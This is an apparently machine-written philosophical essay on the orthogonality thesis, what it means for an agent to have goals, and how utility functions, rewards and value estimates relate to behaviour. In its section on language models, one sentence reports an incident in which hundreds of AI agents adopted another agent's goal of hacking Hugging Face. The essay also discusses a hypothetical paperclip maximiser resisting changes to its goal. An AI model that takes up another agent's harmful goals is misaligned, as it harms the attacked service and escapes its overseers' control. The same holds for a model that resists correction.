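# The orthogonality thesis and the definition of agency: must an agent have internal motivation?

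## The orthogonality thesis and what it assumes about goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A mind far more intelligent than any human, for example, might care only about counting grains of sand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a common premise in arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine would recognize that some aims are pointless or cruel and drop them. People who make these arguments use the thesis mainly to counter the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do so.

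The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

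In the paperclip example, the machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is making paperclips. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues only as means to that end, such as steel, electricity, money and perhaps the goodwill of its engineers. It would abandon any of these that stopped helping it make paperclips. Its intelligence is its skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. "Motivation" is the loosest of the terms and covers whatever feature of the machine makes it pursue paperclips rather than something else. The machine is also an artificial agent, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines very roughly as an AI system that has goals concerning the outside world and beliefs about that world, and acts in the ways it believes will serve those goals best.

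Bostrom also held that a paperclip maximiser would resist any attempt to change its goal. If its top goal is X, and turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to make the change. He applied this reasoning to machines with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". It need not apply to people, whose competing drives, plans and ideals often leave no obvious top goal, and perhaps none at all. The best-known example of the thesis therefore assumes a goal represented explicitly inside the machine. The 2012 statement of the thesis leaves open whether the thesis itself needs goals of that kind.

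### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He then restated this without the geometry, writing that "more or less any" final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. The geometric version describes a graph on which every point is a possible agent with a certain intelligence and a certain goal. The goal axis is a figure of speech, since goals have no natural order. Under the thesis, an agent's level of intelligence does not determine its final goal.

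Bostrom deliberately wrote "intelligence" rather than "rationality", since some philosophers think being rational includes having good ends. He borrowed an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*: a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Such a man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom took no stand on that, because the man could still predict, plan and choose means impeccably, which is all the thesis requires. He argued similarly that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, an agent might excel at means-ends reasoning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

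Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article on AI alignment (the problem of making artificial agents want what people want them to want), addresses the objection that this thin sense of "intelligence" makes the thesis true by a choice of words. It replies that a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the output of a star, is equally powerful whether or not a philosopher agrees to call it intelligent. The thin sense is therefore the useful one for predicting what such a machine would do.

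Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take too much memory. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom called such constraints weak in 2012, but dropped the adjective when he reworked the passage for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out this change and argues that the exceptions defeat the thesis, because indefinitely large regions of the space of goals cannot be combined with indefinitely large regions of the space of intelligence.

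The complaint is fair if the thesis is read literally, and its defenders have conceded this. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls it false "taken literally" before arguing for a restricted version. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to prove a statement that a more intelligent version of oneself could never prove. Others are too unwieldy to use, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it wonders what to do. Armstrong excludes both kinds and makes no claim about how goals and intelligence change over time. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of manageable complexity and makes no essential reference to the agent's intelligence. These restrictions rule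 out little of practical interest. The thesis still covers a paperclip goal, for example, which is short and does not refer to intelligence.

Among the exceptions, Bostrom also wrote that for an agent to "have" certain motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, which again takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. He offered this as another limit on systems with little intelligence, but it is also the nearest he comes to explaining what having a goal is. If a robot's memory holds a file with the words "maximise paperclips", but no part of its program ever reads the file, the robot contains a description of a goal without having the goal. Something must connect the goal to what the robot does. A component that the decision process uses, as a chess program uses its rule for scoring positions, would surely be enough. Perhaps a decision process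 that produces paperclip-making actions would also be enough, even if an engineer could not point to a separate part of it as the goal.

### Motivation without desires

The same uncertainty appears where Bostrom relates his thesis to David Hume, who held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Hume's view would help the thesis against an opponent who argued that enough intelligence leads to certain beliefs, and that these beliefs lead to certain motives. If Hume was right, the second step fails. Because Hume's theory is disputed, Bostrom described three ways orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong.

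Perhaps beliefs can motivate an agent, but sufficiently strong standing desires can override them. A paperclip maximiser would then be motivated by a moral truth, but more strongly motivated to make paperclips. Or perhaps some beliefs motivate by themselves, but even an arbitrarily intelligent agent need never acquire them. Both suggestions still describe the agent in the familiar terms of beliefs and desires.

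Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that it might be possible to build a cognitive system, "or more neutrally, an 'optimization process'", of arbitrarily high intelligence, with a constitution so alien that it contains "no clear functional analogues" to human beliefs and desires. Hume and his critics disagree about how beliefs and desires relate, so their dispute would not apply to such a system. The thesis would hold if the system could be built to be "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

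It is unclear in what sense the system is "motivated", since it has no desires and nothing that clearly functions like them.

One answer is to define motivation by behaviour alone. An optimisation process is then motivated to make paperclips if it steers the world towards paperclips from many starting points and around many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. The phrase "more neutrally" suggests this reading, and the thesis can then easily avoid depending on Hume. But this reading also changes the subject somewhat, from agents and their motivations to the outcomes that a powerful process could bring about.

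The other answer is that the system does have an inner state that ranks outcomes and, together with the information the system carries, causes its actions, but in a form so strange or spread out that nobody would recognise it as a desire. This uses "motivated" in its ordinary sense. But many philosophers think desires do exactly this, and it is hard to see how such a state could fail to be a functional analogue of a desire. The suggestion then depends on the word "clear", because the system would have an analogue of desire that is merely hard to recognise.

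Bostrom did not choose between these readings. He wanted to work out what very capable systems would do, and may not have needed to choose for that purpose. But other distinctions in the same paper do require a choice. He warns against reading human motives into machines, such as when a driver complains that the car didn't want to start. In a footnote he objects to talk of AI "drives" because the word suggests a felt tug on the will. People file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, without having a drive to do it. So a motive in his sense requires no such tug, yet the car has a motive only as a figure of speech. He does not explain what separates the alien optimiser from the car. The obvious candidate is flexible behaviour, but it could also be an inner state that produces the flexibility.

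Later statements of the thesis are ambiguous on the same point. Arbital describes the paperclip maximiser in two ways. On the simpler description, the machine orders outcomes by number of paperclips, and this ordering plays the role in its reasoning that "better" and "worse" play in human reasoning. On the description that the article calls deeper, the machine evaluates nothing. It works out factual questions, such as how many paperclips would follow from a given action and which action would yield a great many, and acts on the answers. *Orthogonality*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is closer to the second description. It argues that for every mind that could calculate how to produce tiny titanium cubes in return for payment, there is another possible mind with those calculations "hooked right into the action system". This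 second mind might do very well in a written ethics exam, but its calculations about cubes would still determine its actions.

This account may be all anyone needs to predict behaviour. A reader who thinks wanting something takes more than being built to pursue it will object that the account only describes a machine that calculates what to do and then does it, and that nothing in the machine wants cubes.

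### What could exist and what is likely

The mention of payment comes from a thought experiment that Arbital uses to build two versions of the thesis. Suppose aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty earning it. They would ask how many paperclips would result from a policy π₀ (a rule for what to do after every possible course of events), and then how to find a policy π that would produce many. They would keep eating, and they would do whatever science helped. If people can answer these questions for money, a machine can answer them without being paid.

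The weak form of the thesis follows directly, because making paperclips is a tractable goal and so some possible agent optimises for it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. Let *U* be a function that scores outcomes, for instance by counting paperclips. According to the strong form, the thinking an agent must do to pursue *U* is no harder than working out which policies lead to outcomes with a high *U*. The strong form would be false if, say, a paperclip maximiser had to be less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, while an agent that made paperclips for payment had no such limit. It would also be false if keeping a goal over time, or building successors that share it, were especially hard for every goal except kindness. Arbital counts such difficulties as evidence against the thesis.

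Some goals fall outside both forms. Nobody could work out, even for pay, how to keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the universe's quantum state at zero, and no number of apples on a table could be both even and odd. Armstrong, however, considers disproving a basic rule of logic a perfectly good goal for an intelligence, and he notes that mathematicians have occasionally attempted something equivalent. Both forms treat a goal as something an agent can achieve to some degree, whereas for Armstrong it is enough that the agent tries. His own rough test for goals fits his example badly. He proposes in a footnote that a system has goals if it "achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions", but a machine that is bound to fail never achieves the outcome it is after.

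Under both forms of the thesis, the space of possible designs contains at least one agent for each goal, but a particular design may not be able to have every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical blueprint for a learning machine, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Arbital grants that nobody could easily rework it to pursue diamonds in the outside world.

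Well-informed people disagree about the strong form. In the comments beneath the article, Yudkowsky defends a confidence of 99 per cent, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds far too high. They debated whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with equal resources. Christiano agreed that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, but this says little about efficiency. He could imagine minds full of internal processes that tend to multiply for their own sake. Holding such a mind to a fixed goal would take constant effort, which a rival could avoid by letting its character drift. He added that if orthogonality failed, he thought it much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. He made plain that these possible failures were conjectures, and his main point was that nobody understands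 such minds well enough to be so sure.

Another commenter questioned what counts as a "goal", since defenders of the thesis exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The commenter argued that the thesis is a tautology if goals are whatever powerful minds turn out to be able to pursue, and that if goals are whatever current theory has not yet excluded, future theory may exclude more. A defender answered that every argument that relies on the thesis still works without circular preferences, since a paperclip maximiser has none. That is right, but it does not settle what counts as a goal.

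Both the weak and strong versions of the thesis are about which agents could exist. Bostrom noted that the logical possibility of nearly every combination of intelligence and goal does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. If Anyone Builds It adds that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Tarsney distinguishes the thesis from what he calls alignment difficulty, the claim that it is hard to give an artificial agent the values one wants, or at least hard to be confident of success before releasing it. An argument that advanced AI is dangerous needs something like that claim as well. The thesis does not support the idea that the goals of intelligent machines would be randomly distributed across all imaginable goals, though readers may infer this because "orthogonal" can suggest "uncorrelated". Bostrom also wrote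 that a superintelligence devoted to calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

Much criticism of the thesis also concerns likelihood. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* claims that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete, goals pursued through intelligence and keeping options open have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is bound up with values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If sound, either argument would be a reason not to expect paperclip maximisers, but neither shows that one could not exist, because somebody might build one by means other than evolution or competition.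 The objection that a mind able to reflect could not keep an arbitrary goal is more threatening to the thesis, because it challenges whether such a mind is possible at all.

### Five test cases and three questions

How much the thesis covers depends on which systems have goals, and five cases prompt conflicting intuitions about that. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It brings the room to the same temperature from many starting points, so it has a goal by Armstrong's rough test, though hardly anyone thinks it wants warmth. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) similarly argues that a motion-sensitive light switch can start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus but has little agency beyond that.

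In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung counts a bacterium's movement away from noxious substances as pursuing a goal in a minimal sense. The philosopher Fermín Fulda considers bacteria too adaptive to be mere machines, but says they lack a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. Unlike a thermostat, a bacterium also has something at stake, because it can die.

Within its game, a chess engine plans far better than any bacterium, but losing does not harm it. Dung observes that we can sometimes understand such an engine better by attributing goals to it, such as capturing the opponent's queen. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, even developed its own way of evaluating positions.

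The language model is the most disputed of the five. Tarsney judged in 2025 that such models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that they behave agentically inside a larger system that takes an objective from a user, carries out the model's plan and returns the results. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reports that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and regard current models as full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. It has also become harder to maintain that the goal always belongs to the human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent supplied it.

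The last example is the paperclip maximiser, whose internal workings are whatever the person describing it chooses. This makes it a clear example but a slightly misleading one, because it is easy to imagine it with an explicit goal and then apply the conclusion to systems that have no such goal.

What the thesis means in these cases depends on three questions. The first is what it means to have a goal, and work published in 2026 still gives opposite answers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that directs behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, defines agents by complex behaviour that tends to bring about particular states of affairs, and uses "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense".

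If an agent must have an internal motivational state, one that represents or ranks outcomes and helps to cause what the agent does, then a thermostat is not an agent and a bacterium may not be one either. Bostrom's alien optimisation process may also fail to qualify, in which case a thesis about "possible agents" would not apply to the system he used to defend it.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the prospects an agent prefers have higher expected value. Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for a machine with such a function written into its program, because one can replace the function with another. Neural networks, genetic algorithms (programs that improve by variation and selection) and human beings do not have a utility function written into them, so the thesis needs an argument in their case. That argument has to begin with what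 one would alter in them to change their goals.

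## Utility functions: a summary of choices or a state inside the agent

Economists ascribe utility functions to people, although nobody has found one in a brain. They rely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, some utility function reproduces all of them. An observer can build this function from the preferences alone, without looking inside the agent. Writers on AI often borrow the result and then treat the function as what drives the machine. That step needs a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't show that the function exists inside the agent.

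### Building utilities from preferences

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The four conditions, or axioms, are then:

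- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Completeness allows an agent to value an apple and a banana equally, but it does not allow the agent to have no view, as many people have none on whether justice matters more than mercy. Independence applies to choices between gambles. Suppose two coins have the same weighting and both give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, however small the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in what heads would bring.

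According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u with two properties. A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes:

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

An observer can work out a person's utilities from her choices. Suppose a woman prefers an apple (A) to a banana (B), and a banana to chocolate (C). The observer sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offers her a choice between a banana for certain and a lottery between the apple and the chocolate. She takes the banana when the lottery gives only a small chance of the apple, and takes the lottery when the apple is nearly certain. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability in between. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of the apple and a 30 per cent chance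 of the chocolate. The two options then have equal utility, so u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The observer can now use this number to predict choices that she has not yet made. Suppose she must choose between an even chance of banana or chocolate and a 40 per cent chance of the apple with chocolate otherwise. By independence, the observer can replace the banana in the first lottery with the 70:30 lottery that she likes equally well. She therefore likes the first lottery as much as a 35 per cent chance of the apple with chocolate otherwise, so she should choose the second. On this scale, an outcome's utility is the chance of the apple, with chocolate as the alternative, that she likes as much as the outcome itself.

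The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. The observer could replace u with v = 100u − 50, which gives the apple 50, the banana 20 and the chocolate −50. Her choices would stay the same, because the lottery's value, 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−50), is also 20. Any function au + b with a positive works equally well. Squaring the numbers does not work, because the banana would score 0.49 while the lottery she finds equally good would still score 0.7. Her preferences therefore fix the utilities only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It is meaningful to say that the step from chocolate to banana is 70 per cent of the step from chocolate to apple, but not that one outcome has twice the utility of another or that the woman gets more utility from a banana than her neighbour does.

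### What the numbers describe

The observer needed to know only what the woman preferred and learned nothing about how she came to prefer it, so her utility function can be read in two ways. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines behaviourism as the view that preferences, beliefs and other mental states in social science are only constructs that redescribe behaviour, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena, with the same standing as electrons and other things that scientists cannot observe directly. A mentalist would say that the function describes the state that led the woman to choose the apple, while a behaviourist would say that it only summarises when she chooses apples.

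In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) distinguishes the view that the numbers in a utility function are psychologically real from the view that they merely represent the agent's preferences. He observes that philosophers typically hold the first view and economists the second. His wording allows an intermediate position, in which the woman's preference for apples is a real state of mind but the figure 0.7 only represents it.

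The behaviourist has a good case. Utilities are derived from preferences, so the apple has a higher utility because she prefers it, and it seems backwards to explain her preference by the utility. A utility function can also summarise the choices of very different agents. A person, a company and a computer program might all satisfy the axioms through quite different mechanisms, and an economist predicting a market can ignore the differences. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" on roughly these lines. According to Dietrich and List, they held that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

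Behaviourism is also better suited to advising people. Okasha argues that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable for this, although he prefers the mentalistic one for description. If utility measures a strength of desire that exists before any choice between lotteries, someone may reasonably ask a mentalist adviser why they should maximise its average rather than, say, give extra weight to avoiding the worst case. The theorem gives no reason to, because its utility is whatever quantity the agent's preferences already maximise on average. An adviser can instead recommend the axioms, and anyone who follows them will maximise expected utility in the behaviourist sense without trying to.

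The mentalist's best argument is that a summary of someone's choices cannot explain those choices, because it cannot cause them. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* sets out the complaint that utility is useless for explanation if it merely measures preference and choice merely reveals preference. A summary also gives little guidance about situations unlike those it summarises.

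Dietrich and List illustrate the point with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one if the large apple is gone. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest picks medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second. Perhaps the guest follows a rule of politeness against taking the biggest apple on offer. Or perhaps the guest has preferences over pairs of apples and situations, in which the medium apple is worth more when a larger one lies beside it. The two hypotheses imply the same choices at the table, but they differ about what the guest is thinking and may imply different choices elsewhere. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a fact about which is right, even when the choices observed so far do not settle it. They compare this with archaeology,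 where theories about how people lived are based on evidence such as old pots.

It is harder to infer agents' states of mind from their choices when they must supply their own probabilities, as they do outside casinos. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 50 per cent and values money equally in any weather. Ben thinks the chance is only 25 per cent, but a pound is worth three times as much to him on a wet day. Ann values a pound payable if it rains exactly as much as a pound payable if it stays dry (0.5 × 1 against 0.5 × 1), and so does Ben (0.25 × 3 against 0.75 × 1). They will accept the same bets on the weather while disagreeing about both the likelihood of rain and the value of money. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* covers cases of this kind, in which different combinations of probabilities and utilities yield the same preferences but describe different states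 of mind. Such cases are also a problem for the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson, who relied on representation theorems to argue that an interpreter who knew every physical fact about an agent could work out its beliefs and desires. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* disputes that argument.

Dietrich and List also give a general argument for mentalism. The best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of a preference. In any normal science, scientists provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories posit, as physicists accepted quarks. Economics is a normal science, so economists should accept that preferences are real. This seems persuasive for human beings, but the conclusion depends on what the best theory of a system contains. The best theory of a thermostat includes a temperature sensor and a switch, and nothing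 in it needs to play the role of a preference. Nobody can apply the argument to a neural network until they know what the best theory of the network contains.

Dietrich and List say that preferences motivate an agent's actions while beliefs represent the world, and that playing such a role is at least a sign of a mental state. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* replies that hypotheses about mental states of this kind reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, the mentalist has only redescribed behaviour in mental terms. This objection is stronger against a mentalist who identifies preferences solely by a person's inputs and outputs than against one who also considers how the parts inside affect one another. For example, a chess program that searches ahead and scores the results might make the same move in every position as one that looks up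 moves in an enormous table, but only the first contains a score that affects its choice.

Some philosophers reject the choice between the two readings, or at least the way it is usually framed. Guala, in *Preferences*, treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and have some causal basis, which may differ from one agent to another. Similarly, a glass is fragile because of its structure, but one can call it fragile without knowing what that structure is. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should read the preferences in these models behaviourally. Anyone who accepts this view must look for an agent's motives outside its utility function.

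### Every policy maximises some utility function

If a utility function can score whole histories, every possible pattern of behaviour maximises one. This is a more direct reason to doubt that a utility function reveals motives.

A deterministic policy π prescribes exactly one action after each history of observations and actions. For any such policy, we can define a utility function u over complete histories: u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. If a system follows π, every history that results contains only actions that π prescribes, even if the environment is random, so the system's expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so π maximises expected utility.

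The function also distinguishes π from other policies. A policy that departs from π at some point with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q, so another policy can match π only if the two differ solely in situations that never arise.

A rock has a policy, which is to do nothing after every history. If a utility function assigns 1 to histories in which the rock does nothing and 0 to all others, the rock maximises expected utility. The same construction works for a thermostat, a broken clock, or a robot that twitches forever. With a small change, it also works for behaviour that involves chance. If a machine flips a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, a function that assigns 1 to every history the machine might produce makes its policy optimal, but it also makes always turning left optimal.

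In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues used a version of this construction to reach an optimistic conclusion, that a suitable reward function exists whenever the intended behaviour is possible. Let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. Suppose the system earns a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. The best policy for earning reward is then the intended behaviour. They called the example trivial, and added that a learned model might not have the capacity to represent such a function or enough data to learn it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simpler version for policies that depend only on the current situation, with a reward of +1 when the action matches the policy and −1 otherwise.

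None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms are demanding when applied to an agent's preferences between all lotteries, including many that it will never face. A record of behaviour doesn't determine most of those preferences, so the construction can assign whichever ones satisfy the axioms. The dinner guest's choices looked inconsistent when the options were described only as apples. Once each option is an apple together with everything that happened before and around it, no two choices involve the same options, so no sequence of choices can be inconsistent.

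A behaviourist could object that a rock never chooses anything, so it has no preferences for a utility function to represent. This seems right, but the behaviourist must then explain choosing in a way that does not depend on what goes on inside the chooser. *Decision Theory*, an introduction to the subject for philosophers, says that decision problems arise for agents, which it describes as entities with the resources to "represent, evaluate and change their environments". This description excludes the rock, but it does so by requiring an agent to have the resources for representation and evaluation before any utility function is assigned to it.

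### Restrictions that restore content

The usual way to avoid triviality is to restrict what the utility function can score. The most natural restriction is to let it score only outcomes, meaning the resulting state of the world, and not the actions that led there.

A robot faces two doors, one to the kitchen and one to the garden. It can see where each door leads, and it always takes the left one. It goes to the kitchen when the kitchen is on the left, and to the garden when the rooms are swapped. A utility function over histories can make both choices optimal by rewarding left turns, but a function over rooms can do so only by scoring the rooms equally. Restricting utility functions to rooms therefore rules out describing the robot as wanting to be in the kitchen or in the garden.

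A robot that always takes the left door can still be described as a utility maximiser, because a function that scores every outcome equally makes any behaviour optimal. Ruling out that description requires evidence that the robot cares about some outcomes more than others. Suppose the left door leads to the kitchen and the right to the garden, then the rooms are swapped, and the robot goes left both times even though it costs a penny. Suppose also that the function ranks having the penny above losing it, other things being equal. The first choice requires the kitchen without the penny to score at least as high as the garden with it, and the second requires the garden without the penny to score at least as high as the kitchen with it. Together, these requirements imply that the kitchen with the penny scores strictly higher than itself, which is impossible, so no such function over rooms and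 pennies fits the robot. With this restriction on the function, a system's behaviour could refute the claim that it maximises utility.

This restriction leaves out many ordinary aims, which are not about outcomes in this narrow sense. A climber wants to climb the mountain, and would not be satisfied with a helicopter ride to the top. Someone who keeps a promise may care about having kept it rather than about any result of keeping it. The polite guest cares about how they got the apple. Counting the history as part of the outcome would cover these cases, but it would also allow the trivial function again. So the restriction depends on a judgement about what may count as an outcome, which the theorem does not provide.

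Restricting the form of the reward limits which tasks it can express, but does not exclude the rock. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent experience. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, and its task is to turn the same way in both, either always left or always right. If both policies earn the most reward possible, then turning left and turning right must be equally good in each room. Turning left in one and right in the other will then earn just as much, although it fails the task. The rock's behaviour, however, depends on no memory, and it is optimal for a Markov reward of +1 for doing nothing.

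A simplicity condition works better here. One might say that a system has a utility function only if "it chooses whatever leads to high values of u" is a much shorter description of its behaviour than a direct one. The trivial function fails because it contains a complete copy of the policy, so it can't be shorter than a direct description. The rock fails because "it does nothing" is already as short as a description can be. A chess engine passes because "it plays to win", together with the rules and a search procedure, is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position. This description also predicts its moves in positions that nobody has yet recorded.

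This condition has problems of its own. The length of a description depends on the language, so two observers with different vocabularies may disagree about borderline cases. The condition also makes having a utility function a matter of degree. An agent with very many unrelated wants might fail the test because the list of its wants is long, though it seems odd to conclude that it wants nothing. Real agents also make mistakes, and anyone writing a short description of one must either count these as part of what it wants or explain them as errors.

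A restricted utility function that fits a system well still only describes its behaviour, but the fit is evidence, sometimes strong, about the system's internal states. When a short function over outcomes keeps predicting what a system does in new circumstances, it would be surprising if nothing in the system kept track of those outcomes. This evidence comes from how well a restricted function fits varied behaviour, so merely showing that some utility function exists does not add to it.

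The triviality result also doesn't settle what advanced AI systems will be like. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disputes the conclusion that critics such as Rohin Shah have drawn from such arguments. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. There could be pressure towards such behaviour even though every policy maximises some function, just as a river can wear stones smooth even though every stone has some shape.

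### Utility, reward and learned value

In discussions of AI, people often confuse the utility function with two concepts from reinforcement learning that also assign numbers, the reward function and the value estimate. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system's behaviour changes in response to scores.

The reward function supplies the scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the user defines this function to encourage the agent to behave as desired. It normally gives a number for each step, whereas a utility function over histories gives one number for the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn such a utility function into rewards. The reward for a step is the utility of the history after the step minus its utility before. If the utility of a history is the number of paperclips made in it, then a step that produces two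 paperclips earns a reward of 2, and the rewards add up to the total number of paperclips.

In general, this recipe requires a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor set by that experience. So even preferences that satisfy the four original axioms may have no reward function of the usual kind. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to criticise the popular "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward. If the hypothesis is true, the parts of any goal can always be compared with each other.

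A value estimate is a prediction of reward still to come. For a policy π and a situation s, the true value is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each later step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts distant rewards, and E is the average over what might happen. In a game where only winning earns a reward, the value of a position reflects the chance of winning from it. AlphaZero's evaluation of chess positions is an estimate of this general kind. Such estimates guide behaviour directly, but they can be wrong.

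*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives a small program that shows how an agent's behaviour can fail to match its internal utility function. The program assigns a utility to each possible final number in a game, works backwards to find the value of every earlier position, and stores these values in a cache to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the player starts at 3 and has two moves, each of which either adds one or doubles the number. Finishing on 8 has utility 1 and any other result has utility 0. The best play is to add one and then double, so with one move left, position 4 has a value of 1 and position 6 has a value of 0. If a fault swaps these two entries in the cache, a player who relies on it will double first and finish on 7 or 12, even though its utility table still favours 8.

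In a trained system, the reward function, the learned value estimate and the utility function that summarises behaviour can all differ. Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch coffee in a building where the coffee machine always stands at the east end of a corridor, and reward it whenever it reaches the machine. After training, someone moves the machine to the west end, but the robot still goes east. The reward function, if it is still running, still rewards reaching the machine. The robot's learned value estimate, if it has one, is high near the east end, which was accurate during training. A utility function that summarises the robot's behaviour might assign high utility to being at the east end, or it might assign high utility to getting coffee and attribute the mistake to a false belief about where the machine is. Behaviour over a longer period may favour one summary over the other,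 for instance if the robot finds no coffee and looks elsewhere.

Leike and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy the reward–result gap, meaning the difference between the reward function that engineers supply and the one the agent seems to be optimising, judging by its policy. They point out that the gap can arise even if the supplied function is correct, for example because the system explored too little in training. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the agent's own preferences from those of a designer who wants the agent to pursue some purpose. In practice, the reward function usually expresses the designer's preferences. One therefore cannot infer an agent's motives from the reward used to train it.

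### What would have to change for a goal to change

Armstrong's easy case for the orthogonality thesis was a machine with a utility function written into its program. The mentalist reading is plainly correct for such a machine, at least in the modest sense that the function is part of the machine and affects what it does. In the number game, if an engineer changed the table to favour 12, a working player would double twice.

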